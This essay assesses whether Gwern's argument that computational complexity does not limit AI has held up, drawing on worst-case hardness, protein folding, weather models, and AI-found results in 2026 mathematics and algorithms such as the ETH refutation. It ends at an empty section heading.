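# Gwern's "Complexity no Bar to AI" and how its reasoning has held up

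## The argument Gwern answered and the essay's reply

*Complexity no Bar to AI* is an essay by Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer who publishes long research essays on a personal website. Gwern began it in 2014 and has revised it several times since. It responds to an objection to the idea that artificial intelligence could far outstrip people. The objection is that most problems worth solving are so hard, in a precise mathematical sense, that even a much better machine would get only a little further with them than a person does, and so would change the world only a little. Gwern thinks this argument fails at nearly every step. Judging the reply requires some computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size.

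### Growth rates, P and NP

Sorting a list is a standard example of an easy problem. Merge sort, a common method, splits the list in half, sorts each half the same way and merges the results. The number of comparisons grows roughly as n log n, where n is the number of items, so sorting a thousand items takes about 10,000 comparisons and sorting a million takes about 20 million. Doubling the list slightly more than doubles the work. Computer scientists write this growth rate as O(n log n), where the "O" means that any fixed multiplier is ignored.

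In the travelling salesman problem, by contrast, a salesman has to visit n cities and return home by the shortest route. Trying every route means checking (n − 1)!/2 of them. With 15 cities there are about 44 billion routes, and a machine that checks a billion a second finishes in under a minute. The same machine needs nearly two years for 20 cities and nearly ten million years for 25. Faster exact methods exist, but the classic one still takes on the order of n²2ⁿ steps, so each extra city roughly doubles the work. A computer a thousand times faster lets that method handle only nine or ten more cities, while merge sort can handle a list several hundred times as long. This contrast gives the complexity argument most of its intuitive appeal.

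A problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that never exceeds a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. It is in NP if an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Whether a tour shorter than 1,000 kilometres exists is a question in NP, since anyone can add up the legs of a proposed tour. Every problem in P is also in NP. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem in NP. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard. Nobody knows a fast general algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most theorists believe that none exists (the conjecture P ≠ NP).

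"Fast" has a narrow meaning here. Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist, defines it as a deterministic machine finding the correct answer every time in a polynomial number of steps. He lists other readings, including algorithms that use randomness, quantum algorithms and algorithms that work only on most inputs, and adds that many of these are better for particular applications. The narrow definition also leaves out the constant factor, a fixed multiplier on running time that depends on hardware and implementation. Hardness results of this kind usually concern the worst case, meaning the hardest inputs of a given size, whereas a delivery firm mostly meets typical ones. But what counts as typical depends on the distribution of inputs, and a commenter in Hacker News' *Complexity No Bar to AI* thread was wary of anyone who calls an NP-hard problem easy on average without stating that distribution.

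Complexity theory does not measure how much an answer is worth. A route one per cent longer than the shortest may suit the driver just as well, or it may lose the firm a contract.

### Naam and Myhrvold

Gwern's main opponent is Ramez Naam, a science fiction novelist who has taught at Singularity University. In early 2014 Naam wrote two guest posts for the blog of the novelist Charlie Stross. "The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears" set out his case, and the sequel, "Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye", added some mathematics. SelfAwarePatterns' *Are we headed for a Singularity?* (2014) cited both on 15 February. The idea of the singularity they discuss comes from a 1993 essay by Vernor Vinge, who expected machines more intelligent than humans to build still better machines on ever shorter timescales. Naam argued against the most abrupt version, the "hard takeoff", in which a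 godlike intelligence appears almost at once.

Naam's case starts from computational chemistry. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, his updated text of the guest post, he writes that computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since the field began in the 1950s, and the field is still hard. Exact solutions of the governing equation are out of reach for more than a few electrons. Even the fastest and least accurate approximations take work that grows as the square of the system's size. If designing minds is similar, Naam reasons, each generation of self-improving AI gains less than the one before, and the process levels off.

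That conclusion is about speed. In the same text, Naam says he fully believes digital minds are possible and calls their arrival "a big deal", though not a singularity. He also argues, on grounds unrelated to complexity theory, that companies have little reason to build a sentient machine and that real neurons may do far more than simulated ones. Gwern's essay addresses only the complexity argument.

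Gwern later added a quotation from Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's first chief technology officer. It comes from a blog post for Scientific American, *What the History of Math Can Teach Us about the Future of AI*. The post dates from April 2018, since Myhrvold mentions being at the South by Southwest festival "last month" and cites a survey published in March. He had made the same claim in a London lecture, *The Myth of The Innovation Menace*, on 22 February 2018. In both places he argues that some mathematical problems will always be challenging or impossible for computers, so people who can push back the boundary of hard computation will, for now, not run out of work. His topic was employment, and in the lecture he even predicts that machines will one day be smarter than people, though not in the foreseeable future.

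Gwern replies that chess and Go, Myhrvold's own examples of AI success, are computationally hard in the same way that was supposed to protect mathematicians, yet machines beat people at both. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from hardness alone that humans are safe from being outperformed. It does not show that the games have become easy to solve, since a program can beat every human at Go without being able to find perfect play from any position. The program only has to play better than its opponents, who face the same hard problem.

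By 2025 Myhrvold was describing the obstacle in other terms. At an event that The AI Economy's *Microsoft's First CTO Says AI Is 'Three to Five Miracles' Away* (2025) dates to 20 March, he agreed that human-level AI was three to five miracles away and did not mention complexity classes in his answer. GeekWire reported that the one miracle he named was the ability to form a new abstract concept and reason about it. He thought it might arrive the next day or take another ten years.

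### The eight steps

Neither Naam nor Myhrvold set out a full argument that computational complexity would keep AI's effects small. Gwern supplied one by "filling in the gaps" and answered that version, which is paraphrased below.

| Step | Content | Gwern's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are in hard classes such as NP-hard. | The proofs concern exact, general, worst-case solutions, and there are seven ways round them. |
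| 2 | Agents can solve such tasks only at small sizes. | None under its own heading. |
| 3 | The best agent therefore solves only slightly larger problems. | Better code, better hardware and more of it can make the gap large. |
| 4 | Solving slightly larger problems earns only slightly more. | In competition a small edge can take most of the prize. |
| 5 | Slightly greater rewards have small long-term consequences. | Advantages compound. |
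| 6 | An AI that becomes the best agent will therefore have small long-term consequences. | Falls if any of steps 1 to 5 does. |
| 7 | If each AI has small consequences, all AIs together do too. | People can copy an AI onto as much hardware as they have. |
| 8 | AI will therefore have only small long-term consequences. | Unsupported. |

Premise 2, that hard tasks can be solved only at small sizes, deserved more attention than it got. Gwern words it to cover any task "in NP or higher", which makes it false, because NP also contains all the easy problems in P. Even if it covered only NP-hard tasks, it would still require P ≠ NP and would hold only for methods that must be exact on every input. The essay does include evidence against it, that people solve very large instances of hard problems, but Gwern uses this evidence under premise 1 to show that the problems are not so hard in practice.

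Step 7 is also odd because it moves from one AI to all of them, an assumption that is not among the five premises Gwern counts. It needs to be assumed because many small effects can add up to a large one. The copying reply directly opposes this step and does not depend on any machine being smarter than a person. Gwern's example is an emulated human brain, which would have no advantage over people in complexity terms. But anyone with the hardware could run millions of them, and Gwern finds it hard to believe that society would carry on much as before.

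The reconstruction is also stronger than what Naam and Myhrvold claimed. Naam denied a sudden takeoff and Myhrvold denied mass unemployment. Neither wrote that AI would matter little in the long run, and Gwern concedes that Myhrvold only "gestured at" something similar. Refuting the eight steps therefore does not refute much of Naam's position, including the possibility of a slow but very large change.

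In answer to premise 3, Gwern quotes a remark by Aaronson that weakens the premise more than any single item in the table does. If P ≠ NP, the limit applies to all classical digital computation and plausibly to brains as well, so it cannot by itself separate people from machines. To defeat humanity, robots would need only "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics that we picked up" through evolution, not fast solutions to every problem in NP. AI's advantage then depends on how far human heuristics (rules of thumb that usually work but carry no guarantee) fall short of the best feasible ones, and complexity theory gives no figure for that. Aaronson's point establishes only a possibility, so someone who thinks human heuristics are already close to the best available can accept it and still expect AI's advantage to be slight.

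### What a refutation would establish

Gwern calls the eight-step argument valid, meaning that its conclusion follows from its premises, but disputes the premises. Gwern is right that any one successful objection "destroys the argument". Even when each premise is likely, the argument can easily fail, since five independent premises that are each 80 per cent likely have only about a one-in-three chance of all being true. In *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, a friendly rebuttal of Naam's posts, Hertling (2014) compared the whole question to the Drake equation for extraterrestrial life, a series of probabilities that nobody knows well.

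Although the argument fails, AI might still have small or slow effects for reasons unrelated to NP-hardness. Another Hacker News commenter suggested one such reason, which is that a system that learns from physical experiments has to wait for them, and a faster processor doesn't get a particle accelerator built any sooner. Gwern's replies to premises 1 to 5 don't rule this out.

The essay also offers something closer to a positive case, a fable in which two roundworms with 302 neurons each debate whether a far more intelligent creature could exist. The sceptic argues that optimal maze navigation is exponentially difficult, so a worm with 1,000 neurons would gain almost nothing in return for the extra food it needed. Then a developer buys the farm and paves over their compost heap. The sceptic's reasoning has the same form as the complexity argument, and its conclusion is false, because humans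 exist and the returns to more neurons did not run out at 302. The fable is a better reply than disputing a single premise because it shows that this form of reasoning is unreliable. It leaves open whether the returns run out just above the human level.

Gwern also concludes more broadly that complexity classes offer little guidance about what agents can do and show at most that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent. The critics have a point against this broader claim. In *complexity no bar to ai*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the original poster went further than Gwern, calling a problem's complexity class approximately zero evidence for any conclusion. Others replied that learning that sorting takes n log n steps is strong evidence that sorting is easy, and that complexity is a decent heuristic, especially when it describes the average difficulty of finding an approximate answer.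 The poster withdrew the strong version. An engineer can learn something from a problem's complexity class about how much computing a task will take, but the class has no special connection with the human level of performance, which the eight-step argument requires.

Gwern gives no dates or thresholds, so the premises have to be tested one at a time rather than scored as a forecast. Premise 1 becomes less plausible if AI systems regularly find good answers to practical versions of NP-hard problems, and more plausible if they stall there. Testing premise 3 means comparing the size of problem that machines and people can each manage. Testing premises 4 and 5 means checking whether small measured advantages lead to large and lasting gains. A large overall effect of AI on the world would refute step 8 without showing which premise was wrong. For instance, most tasks might really be NP-hard, but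 machines might have surpassed people anyway through sheer quantity of hardware.

### What Gwern wrote before the evidence came in

Some of the essay's best illustrations were written after the events they describe, so they don't count as foresight. The 2024 version names Komodo as probably the top chess engine "as of 2016" and notes that by 2018 human partners no longer made game-playing AI stronger. It cites a 2021 study of how much professional Go players lose with each move. Next to Naam's protein-folding example, it points to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program that made a breakthrough in predicting protein structures in 2020. The answer to Myhrvold dates from April 2018 or later, at least two years after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol.

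The core of the reply was in place by about 2016, when readers discussed the essay online with Gwern taking part. They were already arguing about constant factors, worst and average cases, and whether an agent can control what it cannot predict. One reader quoted a passage in which Gwern objects that a singularity never required endless growth, only growth that stops somewhere above the human level. In that version, Gwern wrote that there is "clear[ly]" no such thing as infinite intelligence. The later text keeps the objection but calls infinite intelligence "unlikely" and adds that Vinge meant the singularity as a metaphor.

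Those claims can fairly be counted as predating everything AI has done since 2016, including AlphaFold 2 and the large language models. The compounding and copying replies are harder to date. One uses the Komodo ratings and the other mentions AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game player of December 2017, so their present versions date from sometime between those years and 2024. The reasoning may be older than the examples, but we can safely say Gwern published both replies beforehand only for events after 2024.

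## Worst-case hardness and what AI solves in practice

According to premises 1 and 2, most tasks an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or worse, and agents can solve such tasks only at small sizes. Gwern replies that the hardness proofs concern exact answers on every possible input, which is more than most people need. Relaxing any part of that requirement can make the problem much easier.

### Seven ways round a hard problem

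Gwern lists seven ways to do this, in roughly increasing order of practical importance.

1. A better complexity class. The hardness proof may contain an error, depend on an unproved conjecture such as P ≠ NP, or apply only to classical computers. A quantum computer might simulate molecules that defeat ordinary machines.
2. Randomness. The Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers wrongly passes a non-prime at most a quarter of the time, so forty independent rounds bring the chance of error below one in 10²⁴.
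3. Typical inputs. Quicksort needs about n² steps on the worst lists, but on ordinary ones it usually beats merge sort.
4. Specialising. A program that sorts people by age can count how many there are of each age. It never compares two people, so it escapes the n log n limit on sorting by comparison.
5. Approximation. A delivery firm can accept a route slightly longer than the shortest.
6. Changing the problem. If a warehouse robot steers badly, the owner can put lines or barcodes on the floor.
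7. Problems humans never attempt. PlaNet, a neural network from Google, guesses where on Earth somebody took a photograph. Gwern can't imagine a person beating it or even trying.

Some of these ways around worst-case hardness are much stronger than others. Nobody has shown that P = NP, and most theorists think randomness never turns an exponential problem into a polynomial one. Changing the problem leaves the original as hard as before, but it still counts against premise 1, which is about the tasks an agent needs to solve. The argument depends mostly on solving typical inputs, specialising and approximating.

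Trying every route in the travelling salesman problem becomes hopeless at about 25 cities, but Gwern notes that researchers have found exact shortest tours for up to 85,900. By 2007 they had also found a world tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474 per cent of the optimum. Mathematicians can establish this without knowing the best route, by calculating a length that no route could beat and comparing their own route with it. Premise 2 therefore fails even if it covers only NP-hard tasks. However, both results came from conventional algorithms written by people, so they are evidence about computers in general and not about AI in particular.

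A large problem can also be easier to solve than a small one. The satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard, asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Gwern cites an airport-planning formula with 417,476 variables and 92.9 million clauses that a standard solver handled within its time limit. *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* (Dean and Naibo, 2024) describes a much smaller formula, with only 3,745 variables, that encodes whether the numbers from 1 to 7,825 can be coloured in two colours so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² share a colour. Showing that they cannot took more than four years of processor time and produced a proof of over 200 terabytes. The solver succeeded on the larger formula because of its structure, which can't be inferred from its size or from the fact that satisfiability is NP-hard.

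Finding an approximate answer can also be hard. If every clause contains three different variables, random guessing satisfies seven eighths of the clauses on average. Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any larger fraction for every satisfiable formula is NP-hard. So an agent cannot always avoid the hardness by accepting a slightly worse answer, although this result also concerns the worst case.

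### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists tried for half a century to predict the shape from the sequence. Naam used this as an example of a hard problem, though he wrote only that "some important scenarios" of it are exponentially difficult.

The hardness proofs concern simplified models. In the best known of them, each amino acid either repels water or doesn't, the chain lies on the points of a grid, and the best fold puts as many water-repelling amino acids as possible next to each other. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding this fold is NP-hard on a three-dimensional grid, and Pierluigi Crescenzi and colleagues proved the same for a two-dimensional grid. Both proofs allow any sequence, including those that no organism has ever made.

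In CASP, a contest held every two years, researchers test their methods by predicting protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100. The organisers consider a score of about 90 comparable with laboratory results.

The theorems and this success are compatible because they concern different tasks. Evolution has favoured sequences that fold reliably, many of them in under a second, so natural proteins are a very unusual sample of all possible chains. AlphaFold 2 had also learned from roughly 170,000 known structures, and it compared related sequences from different species, information the grid models leave out. It only had to find a shape close to the real one, not the exact lowest-energy fold. In Gwern's terms, it combined typical inputs, specialisation and approximation.

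AlphaFold 3, from 2024, extended the method to proteins bound to DNA, RNA and small molecules. At CASP16 that year, the assessors found that predictors had largely solved the folds of single protein domains, the compact units that make up larger proteins. RNA structures were still difficult to predict, as were those of many antibodies bound to their targets. Going into 2026, predictors also struggled with proteins that switch between shapes or have no fixed shape, and with the effect of a single mutation on stability. They predict a protein's final shape without simulating how it folds, so Naam's point about how much computation exact physics requires still holds. But in his example, NP-hardness did not prevent useful predictions.

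Protein folding might be an unusually favorable case for AI, since evolution supplied the regularities that AlphaFold 2 exploited. No similar process has selected mathematical problems for being easy.

### Mathematics

Myhrvold relied on the fact that computers can never solve some mathematical problems. This is a stronger limit than NP-hardness. For any consistent set of axioms rich enough for ordinary mathematics, no algorithm can determine, for every statement, whether the axioms prove it.

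Dean and Naibo built on this in 2024, updating an argument that James Lighthill and Michael Rabin made in the 1970s. They start from the premises that finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics and that the complexity of deciding provability accurately measures how hard it is to find them. Their other premises are that deciding provability has very high complexity and that no machine people can build and use will decide arbitrary instances of a problem that complex. They conclude that AI will not substantially reduce the difficulty of finding proofs.

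The complexity premise holds even for an arithmetic with addition but no multiplication. An algorithm can decide every statement in that theory, but Rabin and Michael Fischer proved that any such algorithm needs more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some statements of length n, where c is a positive constant.

Dean and Naibo then examined three open questions that computers had helped to settle. They argued that in each case the computer used brute force and needed to find only one finite object to settle the question. The Riemann hypothesis implies, roughly, that the prime numbers deviate no more from their expected frequency than chance would allow. Unlike the three settled questions, it has an equivalent version stating that every whole number has a certain checkable property, so no finite number of checks can prove it. Dean and Naibo knew of no high-profile open question that computers had resolved,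 and expected AI's influence on mathematics to "remain evolutionary rather than revolutionary". They also wrote that a computer solution to a longstanding problem would be "highly germane" to their argument.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that there was no conventional paper. Alpöge instead published about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

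The next day, the developers of Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes four checks. Experts had already vetted the library's statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled without error and that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms.

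Dean and Naibo's complexity and hardware premises are still true, since no computer can decide arbitrary statements, but their measurement premise fails. The difficulty of deciding every statement one could write down does not measure the difficulty of proving the statements mathematicians care about. Dean and Naibo saw this weakness themselves and asked whether "naturally occurring open questions" might be easier than arbitrary ones. They called the issue one "of considerable import" and knew of no systematic attempt to answer it.

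Calling the new proof brute force as well would not save their argument. They had already stretched that term to cover FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that improved a result in combinatorics after about 2.5 million attempts. Checking every candidate would have meant more than 10¹⁹⁷⁵ sets. If brute force includes methods that skip almost every candidate, we can no longer infer from the number of possibilities what brute force can't do.

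A better objection is that AI may have solved only the famous problems that happened to suit it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, answers that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. He adds that only a week before the proof, forecasters had expected it in 2035 (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). This makes cherry-picking less likely, but one theorem can't show how many other natural questions AI can solve. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, now calls P versus NP the "Final Boss".

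Myhrvold's claim about employment has held up better than his reason for it. Aaronson expects mathematicians to spend years extracting the ideas from the 17 million lines, so they still have work for now.

### What the critics got right

Around 2016, a reader who studied complexity theory disagreed with Gwern online. The theorist accepted that constant factors and typical inputs matter, but argued that many problems are difficult in practice and that complexity theory explains why. The examples included airline scheduling, theorem proving, finding bugs in programs and protein folding. The theorist conceded that AI would beat humans at such tasks, but said it could not reach the best possible answers and so would not be omnipotent. Gwern's essay ends by accepting the same limit, so the two disagreed mostly about emphasis.

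The theorist's favourite example was Go. On boards of unlimited size, Go is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, a class that contains all of NP. The theorist thought that even a quantum computer the size of the galaxy might never work out who wins from a random position.

The theorist's expectations about the pace of AI were less sound. The theorist expected progress to slow again once researchers had exhausted neural networks, but ten years later that slowdown has not come. The theorist also listed theorem proving and protein folding among the problems AI would be unable to solve. Those now look like poor choices, although the theorist can fairly say that the list meant general and optimal solutions. Alpöge's proof is now a severe test of the theorist's claim that a decent mathematics student can understand any proof given enough time.

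The theorist's other main example was chaotic systems, which the theorist suggested AI might never be able to predict "really well". Gwern responded with the example of weather, citing a remark usually credited to John von Neumann that people would predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones.

Forecasting has improved since then, partly through AI. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running a machine-learning model alongside its physics-based one, and reported gains of up to 20 per cent on some measures. The US weather agency NOAA introduced its own AI models that December. NOAA found that a set of AI forecasts from slightly different starting points stayed useful for 18 to 24 hours longer than the conventional set. However, its single-forecast AI model did worse at predicting the intensity of tropical cyclones.

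An extra day is valuable, but chaos still limits forecasts, because small errors in the starting measurements grow until the forecast is useless, traditionally after about two weeks. This limit comes from missing information and has little to do with NP-hardness, so a faster computer would not remove it. The limit may be further off than people thought. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, a Google DeepMind weather model, until its forecasts matched what had happened, and the forecasts then kept some skill beyond 30 days. Real forecasters can't make this adjustment because it requires knowing the later weather. The second half of von Neumann's remark was about controlling the weather, which nobody does. The theorist's cautious claim about chaos therefore still looks reasonable, though Gwern was right that much useful prediction is possible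 within the limit.

### A proof about learning human behaviour

In 2024, Iris van Rooij and colleagues applied complexity theory to AI development in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer who can freely sample examples of human behaviour, each pairing a situation with a suitable response, and who wants a program that responds suitably even slightly more often than chance. They argue that no efficient method can reliably produce such a program, and that building human-like AI by learning from data is therefore intractable.

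Michael Guerzhoy's *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) identifies a gap between the theorem and this conclusion. The informal argument is about human behaviour, but the proof lets the examples come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. Some of those distributions may be impossible to learn even if human behaviour is not. The same gap separates arbitrary amino-acid chains from natural proteins. Closing it would require a precise account of what makes human behaviour hard to learn. Guerzhoy doubts that proofs in this style can succeed, but he does not claim to have proved the opposite, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown human-level AI to be inevitable.

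Large language models already respond suitably far more often than chance in a wide range of situations. Because they are finite systems, their success can't disprove an asymptotic theorem, but it makes it hard to believe that this theorem describes the human data they learned from.

### Complexity class as evidence

The LessWrong poster who claimed that a problem's complexity class is almost no evidence of its practical difficulty soon gave up the strong version of the claim. Another post on the forum, *10 quick takes about AGI*, argues that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI, because a solver can exploit a regularity in the case at hand or avoid the problem altogether. A commenter objected that intelligence must eventually reduce to searching through possibilities, and that the number of possibilities grows explosively. One person replied that engineers design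 engines and processors without trying every design.

Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research lab, defended the opposite view in his 2025 Pebblebed essay *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*. He argues that nobody can prove theorems about intelligence because it has no technical definition, whereas hardness results apply to every solver, however clever. He suggests that people who fear AI should build barriers out of hard problems, as cryptographers do, and he expects naturally occurring hard problems to limit AI anyway.

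Adams is right that hardness is the better-defined idea. A proof about all algorithms covers future AI, but only on the task in the proof. His examples are the travelling salesman problem, satisfiability and packing the most valuable items into a bag, and computers routinely solve large practical cases of all three. Someone who knows only that a problem is NP-hard should expect trouble getting exact answers on arbitrary inputs, but much less trouble if the inputs have structure and an approximate answer is enough. Cryptography is the main exception because its designers choose cases they expect to be hard. Even they can't rely on NP-hardness alone, because a proof about the worst case doesn't guarantee that a typical key is hard to break.

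## Constant factors and the hardness results AI proved in 2026

Gwern also argues that a hardness result may rest on a false conjecture, and that constant factors can matter more than growth rates. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow discussed several of the field's strongest conjectures. He wrote that nobody could be completely confident in them, but that computer scientists would probably not disprove them soon. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled some of these conjectures and several others, proving some true and others false.

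### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the version of the satisfiability problem in which every clause contains three variables or their negations. With n variables there are 2ⁿ possible settings, and the simplest method tries them all. The best methods before 2026 needed about 2^(0.39n) steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that, for some fixed c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. This is the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). A stronger version is, roughly, that as clauses get longer, no method does much better than trying every setting.

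ETH is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, and it would have given premise 2 good support. If it were true, making a computer a thousand times faster would add only a fixed number of variables to the hardest formulas it could solve. Anthropic counted more than 800 papers that assume ETH or something stronger, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026).

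On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had refuted ETH. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) says that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, while writing about 14 million tokens (fragments of words). OpenAI's model found one the same day. Fortnow gives OpenAI's bound in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For clauses of any fixed length k, the algorithm decides whether a formula is satisfiable in time

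2^(O(n log log n / √log n)),

multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the formula. OpenAI's computer-checked proof covers a slightly weaker bound that still refutes ETH. Other researchers soon published simpler proofs, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported another on 28 November.

The bound refutes ETH because √log n eventually grows much larger than log log n, so the exponent drops below cn for every fixed c, though very slowly. The table uses base-2 logarithms and sets the hidden constant to 1.

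| Variables (n) | log n | log log n | √log n | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 16 | 4 | 4 | n |
| 2^256 | 256 | 8 | 16 | n/2 |
| 2^4,096 | 4,096 | 12 | 64 | 3n/16 |
| 2^65,536 | 65,536 | 16 | 256 | n/16 |

At 65,536 variables, the bound is no better than trying every setting. The exponent falls to n/2 only at 2^256 variables, about a thousandth of the number of atoms in the observable universe. The bound beats the older 2^(0.39n) methods only with more than 2^500 variables. A standard solver handled the airport-planning formula, which has 417,476 variables, but the bound for a formula of that size is roughly 2^408,000 steps.

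The real algorithms need even larger inputs. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to calculate when its method stops being an exhaustive search. The version in the main text searches exhaustively on every formula with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables. An appendix version does so below 2^131,071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that by Anthropic's own analysis, its algorithm overtakes brute force at more than 10^10,000 variables. Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, gives 10^(10^25) for OpenAI's method, but he got that figure from ChatGPT, so Szeider's calculation is the better guide.

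Gwern's essay mentions "galactic algorithms", the computer scientist Richard Lipton's name for methods that beat their rivals only on inputs too large ever to occur. Recht traces the problem to 1965, when Jack Edmonds proposed defining a "good" algorithm by how its running time grows. Edmonds worried that a rigid criterion would hold back useful methods that didn't meet it. Later theorists settled on polynomial time as the standard, under which an algorithm that takes n^1000 steps counts as fast.

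The new algorithms also don't speed up every NP-hard problem. Fortnow warns on the blog Computational Complexity that they don't improve on known methods for the travelling salesman problem, because translating it into a formula creates too many variables. A simple translation has one variable for each statement "city i comes in position j", which makes n² variables for n cities. An algorithm that takes well under 2^(n²) steps is then still far slower than the classic method, which takes about 2ⁿ.

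Gwern was therefore right that a widely believed hardness conjecture could fail, and right to rank such a failure as the least important way around a hard problem, since the refutation has not helped anyone solve a larger formula.

### Small gains in the exponent

Two other conjectures failed that autumn. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n numbers add up to zero. A clever method takes about n² steps, and theorists conjectured that no algorithm could lower the exponent. They made a similar conjecture about finding the shortest route between every pair of n points in a network, which takes about n³ steps. Bill Gasarch, Fortnow's co-blogger, reports in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) that Anthropic reduced the step counts to n^1.9992 and n^2.9995.

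If the constant factor stays the same, the new 3SUM exponent reduces the number of steps for a list of a billion numbers by less than 2 per cent. The list would need about 10^376 numbers for the steps to be halved. Gasarch had believed both conjectures and ETH. He now suggests conjecturing that 3SUM needs about n^1.5 steps, "at least until AI gives an O(n^1.499999) algorithm".

But a tiny first improvement can lead to a larger one. The fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies, had taken on the order of n log n steps since the 1960s. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI's results of 6 October cut the power of the logarithm from 1 to about 0.9999999999999. Seven weeks later, Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, OpenAI cut it to about one half for circuits built from linear operations and proved that such circuits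 can do no better. The same post reports a proof that the best possible exponent for multiplying matrices is exactly 9/4. Gwern had used the Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm for this task as one of his examples of a method too slow to use. A programmer cannot tell from an exponent of 9/4 whether a method that achieves it will be any more useful.

Gwern's best evidence for the importance of constant factors comes from Donald Knuth, who programmed four algorithms for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Knuth expected an elegant newer algorithm to be the fastest because it examined much of the data half as often. But it took two to three times as long as Joseph Kruskal's algorithm from the 1950s, partly because it used memory badly but mainly because it had a large constant factor.

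In November 2026 three researchers published a deterministic linear-time algorithm for this problem. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas, though Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that the best earlier method was already "ridiculously" close to linear. That month OpenAI also released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, which is one whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the data have. The much older simplex method has no such guarantee, but it already solves most practical cases quickly.

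These examples support Gwern's claim that a program with a better growth rate can still be slower. They give less support to Gwern's use of that claim against premise 3, that the best agent solves only slightly larger problems. Gwern argues that careful code and specialised hardware can make a program several orders of magnitude faster, enough to handle inputs several times larger. This is true when the work grows as n², since a hundredfold speedup then allows inputs ten times as large, but not when it grows as 2ⁿ. To solve much larger exponential problems, an agent has to reduce the exponent, at least on the inputs it meets.

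### Satisfiability solvers in practice

Practical satisfiability solvers do this by exploiting structure. A typical solver guesses the value of one variable and works out what follows. When it reaches a contradiction, it adds a clause that rules out the combination of guesses responsible. On many industrial formulas, a few such clauses eliminate most of the possibilities. Over the past couple of decades, programmers have made solvers faster by orders of magnitude on many practical problems, without improving the worst case.

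AI can now do this kind of work too. In 2025, researchers at NVIDIA described SATLUTION, a system in which language-model agents rewrite a solver's entire code, check that its answers are still correct and measure its speed. The agents started with solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition, an annual contest. The rewritten solvers outperformed the human-designed winners of the 2025 contest.

SATLUTION has been more useful than the refutation of ETH to people who need to solve formulas, although it proved nothing about growth rates. It supports Gwern's view that implementation matters and is evidence that AI can beat expert programmers at improving heuristics. Its evidence against premise 3 is weaker, because a contest measures how many formulas a solver finishes and how quickly, not how much larger a formula it can handle. People can also run the improved solvers themselves, so the advantage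 isn't limited to the AI that wrote them.

These solvers still have weaknesses. Suppose a formula encodes the claim that n + 1 pigeons can fit into n holes without sharing. A solver that relies on clause learning alone needs exponentially many steps to show that this is impossible, while a person can see it at once by counting. The limit applies to that method of reasoning and disappears when the solver can count. Gwern makes the same point more generally: many complexity statements are about a particular algorithm, which is rarely the only way to solve a practical problem.

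### Limits on approximation

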